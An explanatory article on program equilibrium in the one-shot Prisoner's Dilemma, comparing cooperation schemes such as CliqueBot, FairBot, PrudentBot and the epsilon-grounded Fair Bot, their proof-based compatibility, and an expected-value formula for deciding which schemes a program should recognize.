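# Choosing which cooperation schemes an agent should recognize when its counterparts' designs are uncertain

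## Programs that read each other's code before they act

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action on its player's behalf. Game theorists study these games because programs that can read each other sometimes cooperate where players who choose their actions directly would not. Researchers have found several rules that produce this cooperation, but programs that follow different rules do not always cooperate with each other. A developer therefore has to decide which rules a program will respond to, usually before knowing what other developers have written.

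The model has a few plausible applications. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software agents that act for their users on the Internet. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) extend the model to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations (interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). He also said that the model fits trading programs badly, because although they already play against each other, their owners have good reason to keep the code secret.

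### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players can each either take one unit for themselves or give three units to the other. Giving is cooperation and taking is defection. The first player's payoffs, with their conventional letters, are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Defect** | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

A player gets one more unit by defecting, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Yet it leaves both players with 1 when both could have had 3. In repeated versions of the game, cooperation often survives because players can reward or punish each other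 in later rounds, but here they meet only once.

### Program games and program equilibrium

Let *p* and *q* be the two submitted programs, and let *p*(*q*) be the action that *p* outputs after reading *q*. The developers receive the payoffs that the table assigns to the actions *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*). Every program must eventually output an action, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assigns a default action, such as defection, to any program that never halts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither developer could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

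The dominance argument for defection no longer holds when programs can read each other's code. That argument compares a player's two actions while holding the other player's action constant. In a program game, a developer who replaces a cooperating program with a defecting one also changes the code that the counterpart, another developer's program, reads before acting, so the counterpart's action can change too.

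R. Preston McAfee used this in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result independently. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, treated players as algorithms that receive each other's descriptions, and Tennenholtz later introduced the name "program equilibrium". Their common solution is a program that cooperates if the counterpart's text matches its own and defects otherwise. If both developers submit it, each earns 3. A developer who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by deviating.

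A program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program, so it is not obvious that a program can check for its own text. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, instructions followed by a quoted copy of those instructions. The instructions check that the counterpart's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. His appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. He also imagined a tournament, with slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 1, 0), between five copies of a self-recognizing program and five programs that always defect. Each self-recognizer finishes with 13 points and each defector with 9.

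Tennenholtz proved more generally that text comparison can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies, randomized or not, can produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. For instance, two programs could be in equilibrium when one always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Equilibrium reasoning alone therefore gives a developer very little idea of which program the other side will submit.

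### Five schemes for cooperation

A scheme is a rule a program uses to decide, from its counterpart's code, whether to cooperate. The five schemes here follow the definitions that Oesterheld collected. In the pseudo-code, `q` is the counterpart, `C` means cooperate, and `D` means defect. DefectBot is a program that always defects.

**Cooperate with Copies (CwC)**, also known as CliqueBot, is the text-comparing program just described.

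```
CwC(q):
  if q is identical to CwC: return C
  else: return D
```

It cooperates with a copy and defects against DefectBot, whose text is different.

**Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation (DUPOC)**, or FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof about the counterpart's behavior.

```
DUPOC(q):
  if there is a proof that q(DUPOC) = C: return C
  else: return D
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can encode statements about what a program outputs. If PA proves only true statements, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DUPOC defects against it. DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself, for reasons explained below. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it. Both DUPOC and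 CwC meet that standard.

**CIMCIC** stands for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent". Critch and colleagues introduced it as a variant of DUPOC that needs to prove only a conditional statement.

```
CIMCIC(q):
  if there is a proof that
     "CIMCIC(q) = C implies q(CIMCIC) = C": return C
  else: return D
```

CIMCIC and its copy both cooperate, because the two halves of the conditional are the same sentence and the proof is trivial. CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. This makes the conditional true, since a conditional with a false first half counts as true in logic, but PA cannot prove it. If PA proved it, CIMCIC would cooperate and the conditional would be false, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

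**PrudentBot** adds a test to DUPOC. Barasz and colleagues added the test because DUPOC cooperates even with an unconditional cooperator, so it earns 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting.

```
PrudentBot(q):
  if PA proves that q(PrudentBot) = C
     and PA+1 proves that q(DefectBot) = D
         with probability at least θ: return C
  else: return D
```

An unconditional cooperator fails the added test because it also cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against DefectBot, which does not meet the requirement to cooperate with PrudentBot. PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system because PA alone can never prove that a proof-searching program defects, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including every statement that triggers cooperation. Oesterheld added the threshold θ, which the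 original version lacked, to allow for counterparts that randomize.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes the **ε-grounded Fair Bot**, which runs its counterpart's program and copies the result instead of searching for proofs.

```
εGFB(q):
  with probability ε: return C
  otherwise: return q(εGFB)
```

Without the first line, two copies would run each other forever. With it, each call has probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. Every earlier call then copies that action, so two copies cooperate with certainty. The chain averages about 1/ε calls, or roughly a hundred when ε is 0.01. Oesterheld likens the rule to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects, which makes it slightly exploitable. DefectBot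 earns 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average. This doesn't exceed the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3, the limit in Oesterheld's equilibrium result.

### Why two copies of DUPOC cooperate

DUPOC at first seems bound to fail to cooperate with a copy of itself, because each copy must prove something about a program that is searching for a proof about it, apparently in an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

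They missed Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to formal systems that include PA. Suppose such a system can prove that if it proves a particular statement, then that statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. This is a substantial claim, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

For two DUPOC programs, let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, argue as follows.

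1. Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and program 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if A has a proof, B is true, and if B has a proof, A is true. PA can verify both facts by examining the code.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. PA can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
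5. Each program finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate.

No step requires the two programs to have the same source code. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different proof systems, within limits.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues work with a version that tries every proof of up to *k* characters and then gives up. They show that two copies still cooperate when *k* is large enough. They also examine the mirror image of DUPOC, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the counterpart defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, so a developer who chose it because it sounds friendlier would choose badly. The argument above still applies with cooperation and defection swapped, because it never uses the fact that cooperation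 is the better outcome.

### How Cooperate with Copies breaks

CwC needs no logic and almost no computing time, but it depends on two developers writing exactly the same text. Oesterheld gave Filan two examples of how little it takes to go wrong. One developer may leave an extra space somewhere. Or the two may write the same rule in different forms:

```
Developer 1:  if q is identical to me: return C, else return D
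Developer 2:  if q is different from me: return D, else return C
```

Any programmer would call these the same rule, but each program defects because the other's text differs from its own. Both developers earn 1, although both wanted mutual cooperation and each wrote a program that cooperates with a copy of itself.

Howard noticed in 1988 that extra spaces in the code would split a population of self-recognizing programs into types that cooperate only among themselves. He suggested that a program might compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalizes Howard's program to one that also recognizes similar programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run their counterparts'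 code instead of comparing its text, and so treat counterparts that act alike the same way.

A cruder repair is to give the program a list of programs to cooperate with. Howard described a program that stores the text of one particular rival, cooperates with that rival and with its own copies, and defects against everyone else. Barasz and colleagues considered a longer list and warned that its author would have to include only programs that cooperate in return. They objected that a list is still brittle and leaves all the relevant reasoning to be done outside the program. This seems a fair criticism of a theory of reasoning agents, but for a developer who has to release a program, reasoning outside the program is part of the job. Even a developer who prefers proofs or simulation to lists must choose which tests to build in.

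### The developer's decision

A recognizer is the part of a program that tests whether a counterpart follows a given scheme, and a program's support set is the set of schemes its recognizers accept. Each developer chooses a support set before the encounter. Sometimes developers can talk beforehand and agree on one text, and then CwC is enough. The harder and probably more common case is that they write their programs separately and at different times.

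What a program earns by cooperating or defecting depends on the kind of counterpart it meets:

| Counterpart | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator that accepts the program | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator that does not accept it | 0 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a willing cooperator yields 4, but here it does so only if the counterpart cooperates unconditionally. A conditional cooperator responds to rejection by defecting, and both sides get 1. (The ε-grounded Fair Bot is a partial exception, since it still cooperates with probability ε.) Leaving a scheme out of the support set can therefore reduce the agent's payoff by two units in every encounter with a counterpart that would have cooperated. Including the scheme takes computing time and exposes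 the agent to counterparts that pass the test and then defect.

Acceptance must also be mutual, which limits what a developer can achieve by adding recognizers. Suppose a developer wants to cooperate with a CwC program already in circulation and adds a recognizer for its text. The new program accepts the old one, but the old one defects because the new program's text differs from the text it requires. If the new program cooperates because it recognizes the old one, it earns 0. To gain the CwC program's cooperation, the developer would have to submit that program's exact text, whose support set contains nothing else.

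## Which schemes already cooperate with each other

Adding a recognizer for a scheme can raise a program's payoff only if the program would not otherwise cooperate with that scheme. DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded Fair Bot rarely need recognizers for one another, because they examine what the counterpart does, and a program of a quite different design can satisfy them. The fifth scheme, CwC, examines the counterpart's text. Oesterheld worked out the pairings for programs whose proof searches have no length limit. "Yes" means both programs cooperate.

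| | CwC | DUPOC | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded Fair Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CwC** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **DUPOC** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **CIMCIC** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **PrudentBot** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If θ ≤ 1 − ε |
| **ε-grounded Fair Bot** | No | Yes | Yes | If θ ≤ 1 − ε | Yes |

CwC defects against the other four because their text differs from its own. DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot fail to find the proofs they need, so they defect too. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies CwC's defection.

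If ε is at most 2/3, no program can earn more than 3 against any of the other four, so every cooperating pair among them is also a program equilibrium. DUPOC already earns 3 from each of the other three, so a developer who has written DUPOC and expects to meet only these four designs has no reason to write recognizers for the others.

### How a proof search and a simulation can agree

DUPOC and the ε-grounded Fair Bot are perhaps the most surprising pair in the table, since only one of them searches for proofs. Oesterheld's proof again uses Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement that the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with DUPOC, and B the statement that DUPOC cooperates with the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

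1. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A has a proof, B is true.
2. The ε-grounded Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's action. So if B is true, A is true.
3. PA can verify both facts from the code, and therefore proves that if A has a proof, A is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.
5. DUPOC finds this proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded Fair Bot then cooperates whether it copies DUPOC or not.

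Oesterheld treats the random choice as an extra input, a string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all zero and copies its counterpart otherwise. Step 2 only has to cover those two cases, and A holds whatever the bits are.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the conditional statement it has to prove describes how the ε-grounded Fair Bot behaves. Oesterheld explains the general pattern by comparing playing against the ε-grounded Fair Bot to playing against a copy of oneself.

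### When two parameters clash

The ε-grounded Fair Bot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test only if 1 − ε is at least θ. (One proposition in Oesterheld's note counts exact equality as a failure, but its proof and the main theorem count it as a pass, which is what PrudentBot's code implies.)

Suppose that ε is 0.05, so that the ε-grounded Fair Bot defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. Two PrudentBots with different thresholds treat it very differently:

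| PrudentBot's θ | Does 0.95 pass the test? | PrudentBot's average payoff | ε-grounded Fair Bot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | No | 1.15 | 0.95 |

In the second row, PrudentBot defects, but the ε-grounded Fair Bot still cooperates 5% of the time. PrudentBot therefore gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, and the ε-grounded Fair Bot gets 0.95. Each developer loses about two units because one of them chose a slightly stricter number.

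The original PrudentBot from Barasz and colleagues is stricter still. It has no threshold, which amounts to setting θ to 1, so it rejects every ε-grounded Fair Bot, however small its ε.

A high threshold also has little benefit for PrudentBot. The DefectBot test is meant to identify counterparts that PrudentBot could profitably defect against. With θ at 0.9, a counterpart that passes cooperates with DefectBot at most 10% of the time. If it would treat a defecting PrudentBot the same way, defection earns PrudentBot at most 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, compared with 3 from cooperation. Defection matches cooperation only when the counterpart cooperates with defectors two thirds of the time, so on these payoffs a developer could lower θ to 1/3 without letting profitable targets pass the test. That threshold would also admit every ε-grounded Fair Bot within Oesterheld's limit of 2/3. The developer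 of an ε-grounded Fair Bot can also remove the clash by lowering ε, but this makes simulations longer.

### When proof systems differ

Two DUPOCs can cooperate even if they use very different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues require only that the two systems share a base system in which Löb's theorem holds. Both must be able to prove every theorem of the base system, and the base system must be able to verify that they can. The two systems can even contradict each other. For example, a DUPOC that searches for proofs in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, would cooperate with one that searches in PA plus the assumption that PA is inconsistent.

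PrudentBot is less tolerant, because its DefectBot test requires a proof that the counterpart's own search fails. Suppose a developer writes a DUPOC that searches in PA+1 instead of PA. This DUPOC defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A standard PrudentBot runs its DefectBot test in PA+1, so it cannot prove that this DUPOC defects against DefectBot, and it defects. The DUPOC finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and both developers earn 1.

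The remedy is to run the DefectBot test in a stronger system. PA+2 adds the assumption that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 does the same for PA+2, and so on. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much higher system in the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. With PA+5, for example, PrudentBot would cooperate with DUPOCs that search in any system up to PA+4. Developers therefore don't have to agree on one system, but PrudentBot's developer must know roughly how strong the counterparts' systems are, or choose one well above them.

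### When searches have a limit

The results so far assume unlimited proof searches. A real DUPOC only considers proofs up to a fixed length, and if that limit is small enough, it defects against everyone, including a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues judge ten characters too few to prove even that DefectBot defects. They consider a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, more than enough.

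*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that programs with different designs and proof-search budgets can cooperate. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of its counterpart's cooperation exists within its budget. Any two fair programs cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold, provided that each also searches for longer proofs when its counterpart's code is longer. A program has to state its budget in its code, so a counterpart with a much larger budget has slightly longer code. This added search length grows fast enough with code length to cover the longer proofs that such a counterpart requires.

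A DUPOC with a fixed budget makes no such extension, so Critch's theorem doesn't guarantee that two of them with very different budgets will cooperate. The theorem also doesn't give the threshold as a number, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. A developer who wants a "large enough" budget therefore still has to guess.

The argument that DUPOC and the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperate should still hold with finite budgets. Its first two steps describe what the programs do, and they remain true when DUPOC's search has a limit. Critch's theorem can then replace Löb's, and the two programs cooperate if DUPOC's budget is large enough.

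Barasz and colleagues expected all of their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues were less sure and asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with the programs it was meant to cooperate with. Their version cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most *k* symbols each, one that the counterpart cooperates with it and one that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. The outcome against a copy of itself, DUPOC or CIMCIC depends on whether *k* symbols are enough to prove that a search of *k* symbols fails. Both sides cooperate in all three pairings if the necessary proofs fit, and defect in all three if none of them fits.

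Duclaux and colleagues show with a small example that when a program's search for a proof of up to *k* symbols fails, there isn't always a proof within the same limit of what the program does next. Their program searches, within *k* symbols, for a proof that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search cannot succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within *k* symbols, because the search would have found it.

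Whether PrudentBot's proofs fit within its budget depends on an open question in logic about how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least some fixed positive power of *n*. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about *n* symbols are enough, and showing that PrudentBot's proofs fit within its budget would settle it.

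A stronger proof system solves this problem for unlimited searches, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that with limited searches, a developer can only raise the budget. A developer could give the DefectBot test a far larger budget than the rest of the program. This might work, since their open cases all concern programs that share one budget. Until someone proves that it does, PrudentBot's entries in the compatibility table hold only for the version with unlimited searches, which nobody can run.

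### DUPOC against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues call DUPOC's mirror image CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". They conjectured that when the two meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs' symmetry suggests that they should take opposite actions, but the symmetry is incomplete because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them in the proof system they both use.

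Duclaux and colleagues completed it by designing a proof system. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Every symbol counts equally toward the length of a proof. The argument for a DUPOC and a CUPOD with the same budget then runs as follows.

1. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
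2. The same exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns the statement "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" into "DUPOC defects against CUPOD".
3. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. By steps 1 and 2, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would then have proved that CUPOD cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only true statements.
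5. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The result holds for every budget, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but it covers only their proof system. In a system that fixes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping the symbols may turn a valid proof into an invalid one, so the argument fails at step 1.

DUPOC gets a payoff of 4 and CUPOD gets 0. The two schemes are incompatible, but DUPOC's developer has no reason to fix that, since mutual cooperation would give DUPOC only 3.

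CIMCIC's result against CUPOD is still open. Duclaux and colleagues reduce it to questions about proof length like those that PrudentBot raises. Depending on the answers, both programs cooperate, both defect, or only CUPOD cooperates. They studied twelve programs, not including PrudentBot, and settled 69 of the 78 pairings. They traced the other nine to similar questions.

They also found an error in what Critch and colleagues had presented as an easy exercise about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the counterpart's defection. Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough budget it defects against everyone. A proof that "if DIMCID cooperates, the counterpart defects" would make DIMCID defect, and the statement would then be true simply because DIMCID does not cooperate. By the bounded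 version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. This error is a reason for developers who rely on published outcomes to prefer those that a proof checker has verified.

### Where a recognizer would change the outcome

If proof budgets are ample, a developer whose program and counterparts all follow DUPOC, CIMCIC or the ε-grounded Fair Bot does not need to consider programming language, coding style or the choice between proof and simulation. Differences in θ, ε, proof systems or budgets can each prevent cooperation, but the developer can often fix this by changing a setting. When no setting helps, a recognizer sometimes does, depending on how the counterpart makes its decision.

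Suppose a bounded PrudentBot cannot complete its DefectBot test against DUPOC. Its developer could add a line that makes it cooperate if the counterpart's text exactly matches a known DUPOC. That DUPOC then need only follow the new line to prove that PrudentBot cooperates, provided its budget covers comparing the two texts. Both programs cooperate, and each developer earns 3 instead of 1. A similar line would let the PrudentBot with θ at 0.99 cooperate with a known ε-grounded Fair Bot, which would run PrudentBot's code and copy its cooperation. This approach fails with CwC, which rejects any changed text.

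CUPOD's developer would gain even more by adding a line that recognizes DUPOC's text and cooperates. CUPOD already cooperates with DUPOC, but its payoff is 0 because DUPOC can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate. The new line wouldn't change CUPOD's action, but it would make that action easy to prove, so DUPOC would cooperate too and CUPOD's payoff would rise to 3.

The form of the recognizer also matters. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates with DUPOC, but only because its search fails, and whether DUPOC can prove that it will cooperate within DUPOC's budget is one of the nine open pairings. If DUPOC can't, it defects and the other program earns 0. Comparing the two texts directly avoids this uncertainty, but is as brittle as CwC. A DUPOC with a budget of 1,000,001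 characters has a different text from one with a budget of 1,000,000, so a recognizer written for one would not accept the other.

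## The expected value of supporting one more scheme

A recognizer that secures cooperation with some counterparts isn't necessarily worth adding, because it also reduces the agent's earnings in encounters where it doesn't affect cooperation. To decide, a developer can compare the agent's average earnings per encounter with and without the recognizer. No published model appears to include all the losses a recognizer can cause. The formula below is derived from the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and several published models contain parts of it.

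### The gain per encounter

Suppose a developer has a working program and is considering a recognizer for scheme *i*. The new program cooperates if the recognizer accepts the counterpart, and otherwise does what the old program did. Its average gain per encounter is:

```
gain = (R − P)·p·h − (P − S)·q·f − (T − R)·u − c − a·L
```

Here p and q are probabilities, not programs. The terms with payoffs in them come from encounters where the recognizer changes the agent's action:

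| Encounter | Probability | Payoff without the recognizer | Payoff with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counterpart uses scheme *i*, and both programs accept each other | p·h | 1 (P) | 3 (R) | +2 |
| A mimic passes the test and defects | q·f | 1 (P) | 0 (S) | −1 |
| The agent cooperates with an unconditional cooperator it would have exploited | u | 4 (T) | 3 (R) | −1 |

The agent incurs the inspection cost, c, in every encounter. The last term is a, the chance per encounter that an attacker compromises the agent through the added code, times L, the loss when that happens. The developer has to express c and L in the same units as the payoffs.

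p is the probability that a counterpart uses scheme *i* and that the agent does not already cooperate with it, so p can be much smaller than the scheme's share of all counterparts. For example, p is zero for DUPOC's developer when the scheme is CIMCIC or the ε-grounded Fair Bot, however popular they are, because Oesterheld showed that DUPOC already cooperates with both.

Given such a counterpart, h is the chance that the two programs accept each other. It can be below 1 because the recognizer misses some variants of the scheme or because some counterparts reject the agent. It is zero against CwC, which rejects any changed text. The formula treats every failure as mutual defection, which is correct when the recognizer misses the counterpart. But if the recognizer accepts a counterpart that rejects the agent, the agent earns 0 instead of 1. The developer should count such counterparts as mimics,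 even though nobody designed them to deceive.

The agent meets a mimic with probability q, and the mimic passes the test with probability f. Each time a recognizer accepts a counterpart, the agent gains 2 if the counterpart is genuine and loses 1 if it is a mimic. Ignoring other downsides, accepting has positive expected value if more than a third of the accepted counterparts are genuine.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that makes this kind of bet explicitly. It receives a probability for each program that the counterpart might be, rather than the counterpart's code. It applies DUPOC's test to each of these programs and cooperates if the total probability of those that pass is at least α, which they call the caution parameter. With the payoffs used here, one third would be a natural value for α if the programs that pass really do reciprocate and the others defect. They note that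 this program, unlike DUPOC, is exploitable because the actual counterpart may not be one of the programs that passed. The program forms its belief when it meets a counterpart, whereas a developer choosing recognizers has to rely on a prior.

u depends on which program the developer is extending. For DUPOC, which never exploits unconditional cooperators, u is zero. But if PrudentBot's developer let it cooperate with any counterpart that passes DUPOC's test, PrudentBot would stop exploiting unconditional cooperators, and u would equal their share of all counterparts. A recognizer that accepts only the exact text of a known DUPOC would avoid this loss.

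The inspection cost closely resembles the simulation cost, c, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). In that model, one player can simulate the other, learn what it will do and choose the best response. The player then receives the payoff from that response minus c. Simulation is optional there, but the recognizer in this formula runs in every encounter.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of counterparts use a scheme the agent doesn't yet cover, and that mutual acceptance succeeds 90% of the time. Another 5% are mimics, and a fifth of them pass the test. The agent would not have exploited any unconditional cooperators, and inspection lowers its payoff by 0.03. An attacker has a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss of 50.

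```
gain = 2 × 0.10 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.05 × 0.2 − 0 − 0.03 − 0.001 × 50
     = 0.18 − 0.01 − 0.03 − 0.05
     = 0.09
```

The recognizer is worth adding, although half of its benefit goes to costs. Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the break-even prior, the smallest probability at which the recognizer pays for itself:

```
break-even p = [(P − S)·q·f + (T − R)·u + c + a·L] / [(R − P)·h]
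             = 0.09 / 1.8
             = 0.05
```

If only 4% of counterparts used the scheme, the benefit would be 0.072 and the gain would be −0.018, so the developer would do better to leave the recognizer out and accept mutual defection with those counterparts.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

| Input | Value in the example | Gain if halved | Gain if doubled | Value at which the gain is zero |
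|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| h | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 (at h = 1) | 0.45 |
| q | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| f | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.08 | none |
| c | 0.03 | 0.105 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.04 | 0.0028 |
| L | 50 | 0.115 | 0.04 | 140 |

For a given percentage change, p and h matter most, because they multiply the only positive term. A developer could estimate h fairly well by testing the agent against published programs. But a, the chance of a compromise, is much harder to estimate, and an error by a factor of ten seems quite possible. If a were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the gain would be −0.36 and the break-even prior would rise from 0.05 to 0.30, so a is worth investigating as well as p.

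Mimics hardly matter in this example because they are rare and the agent loses only one unit to each. Even if every mimic passed the test, the gain would still be 0.05. But if the agent lost 20 units instead of 1 when defected on, the mimic term would be 0.20 and the gain would be −0.10. The benefit of cooperation matters just as much. With the payoffs from Howard's tournament (3, 2, 1, 0), mutual cooperation is worth only one unit more than mutual defection, so the break-even prior doubles to 0.10 and the recognizer in the example gains nothing.

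Even a perfect recognizer gains at most (R − P)·p per encounter, or 0.20 when p is 0.10, so an inspection that costs more than this is never worthwhile. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) similarly finds that, in a game where group members decide whether to contribute towards a threshold they are unsure of, information is never worth more than the cost of contributing. At a low cost of 0.01, information made groups more successful at nearly every level of risk, but for most priors it changed payoffs little. A developer should likewise judge a recognizer by the agent's payoff and not by how often the agent cooperates.

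The formula also leaves out the one-time work of writing and testing the recognizer. If that work is equivalent to losing 900 units, a gain of 0.09 per encounter offsets it after 10,000 encounters. An agent that will meet only a few hundred counterparts would need a much larger gain per encounter.

The analysis so far treats p as a single known number. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It notes that researchers often neglect the prior over partners, and considers preparing for a worst-case prior instead. Without any limits on the prior, the worst case here is p = 0, and no recognizer with a downside would be worth adding. A developer who is confident that p lies between 0.06 and 0.15 can still add the recognizer in the example, since it gains 0.018 even at p = 0.06.

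### Choosing between overlapping recognizers

A developer with several possible recognizers can't simply evaluate each one separately, because two recognizers may accept some of the same counterparts. Suppose that counterparts use design 1 with probability 0.30, design 2 with probability 0.20 and design 3 with probability 0.10, and that the agent doesn't yet cooperate with any of them. Three recognizers are available:

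| Recognizer | Designs it accepts | Total cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 | 0.10 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 0.15 |
| Z | 3 | 0.05 |

The total cost combines everything that the formula subtracts. If mutual acceptance always succeeds, covering a design is worth twice its probability: 0.60 for design 1, 0.40 for design 2 and 0.20 for design 3. The possible sets then have these values:

| Set | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
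|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| X and Y | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| X and Z | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Y and Z | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The best set is X with Z, although Y alone is worth three times as much as Z alone. X already covers design 2, so Y would add only design 3, which Z adds at a third of the cost. A developer who ranked the recognizers by their separate values and took the top two would choose X and Y, and lose 0.10 per encounter.

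The benefit has diminishing returns: a recognizer never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. Y adds 0.60 to an empty set, 0.20 once X is present, and nothing once X and Z are. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. If g(A) is the benefit of set A, and B contains everything in A, then for any recognizer e outside B:

```
g(A with e) − g(A) ≥ g(B with e) − g(B)
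```

The inequality holds because e adds to A every design that it adds to B. It still holds after subtracting a fixed penalty for each recognizer, since the penalty for e is the same on both sides.

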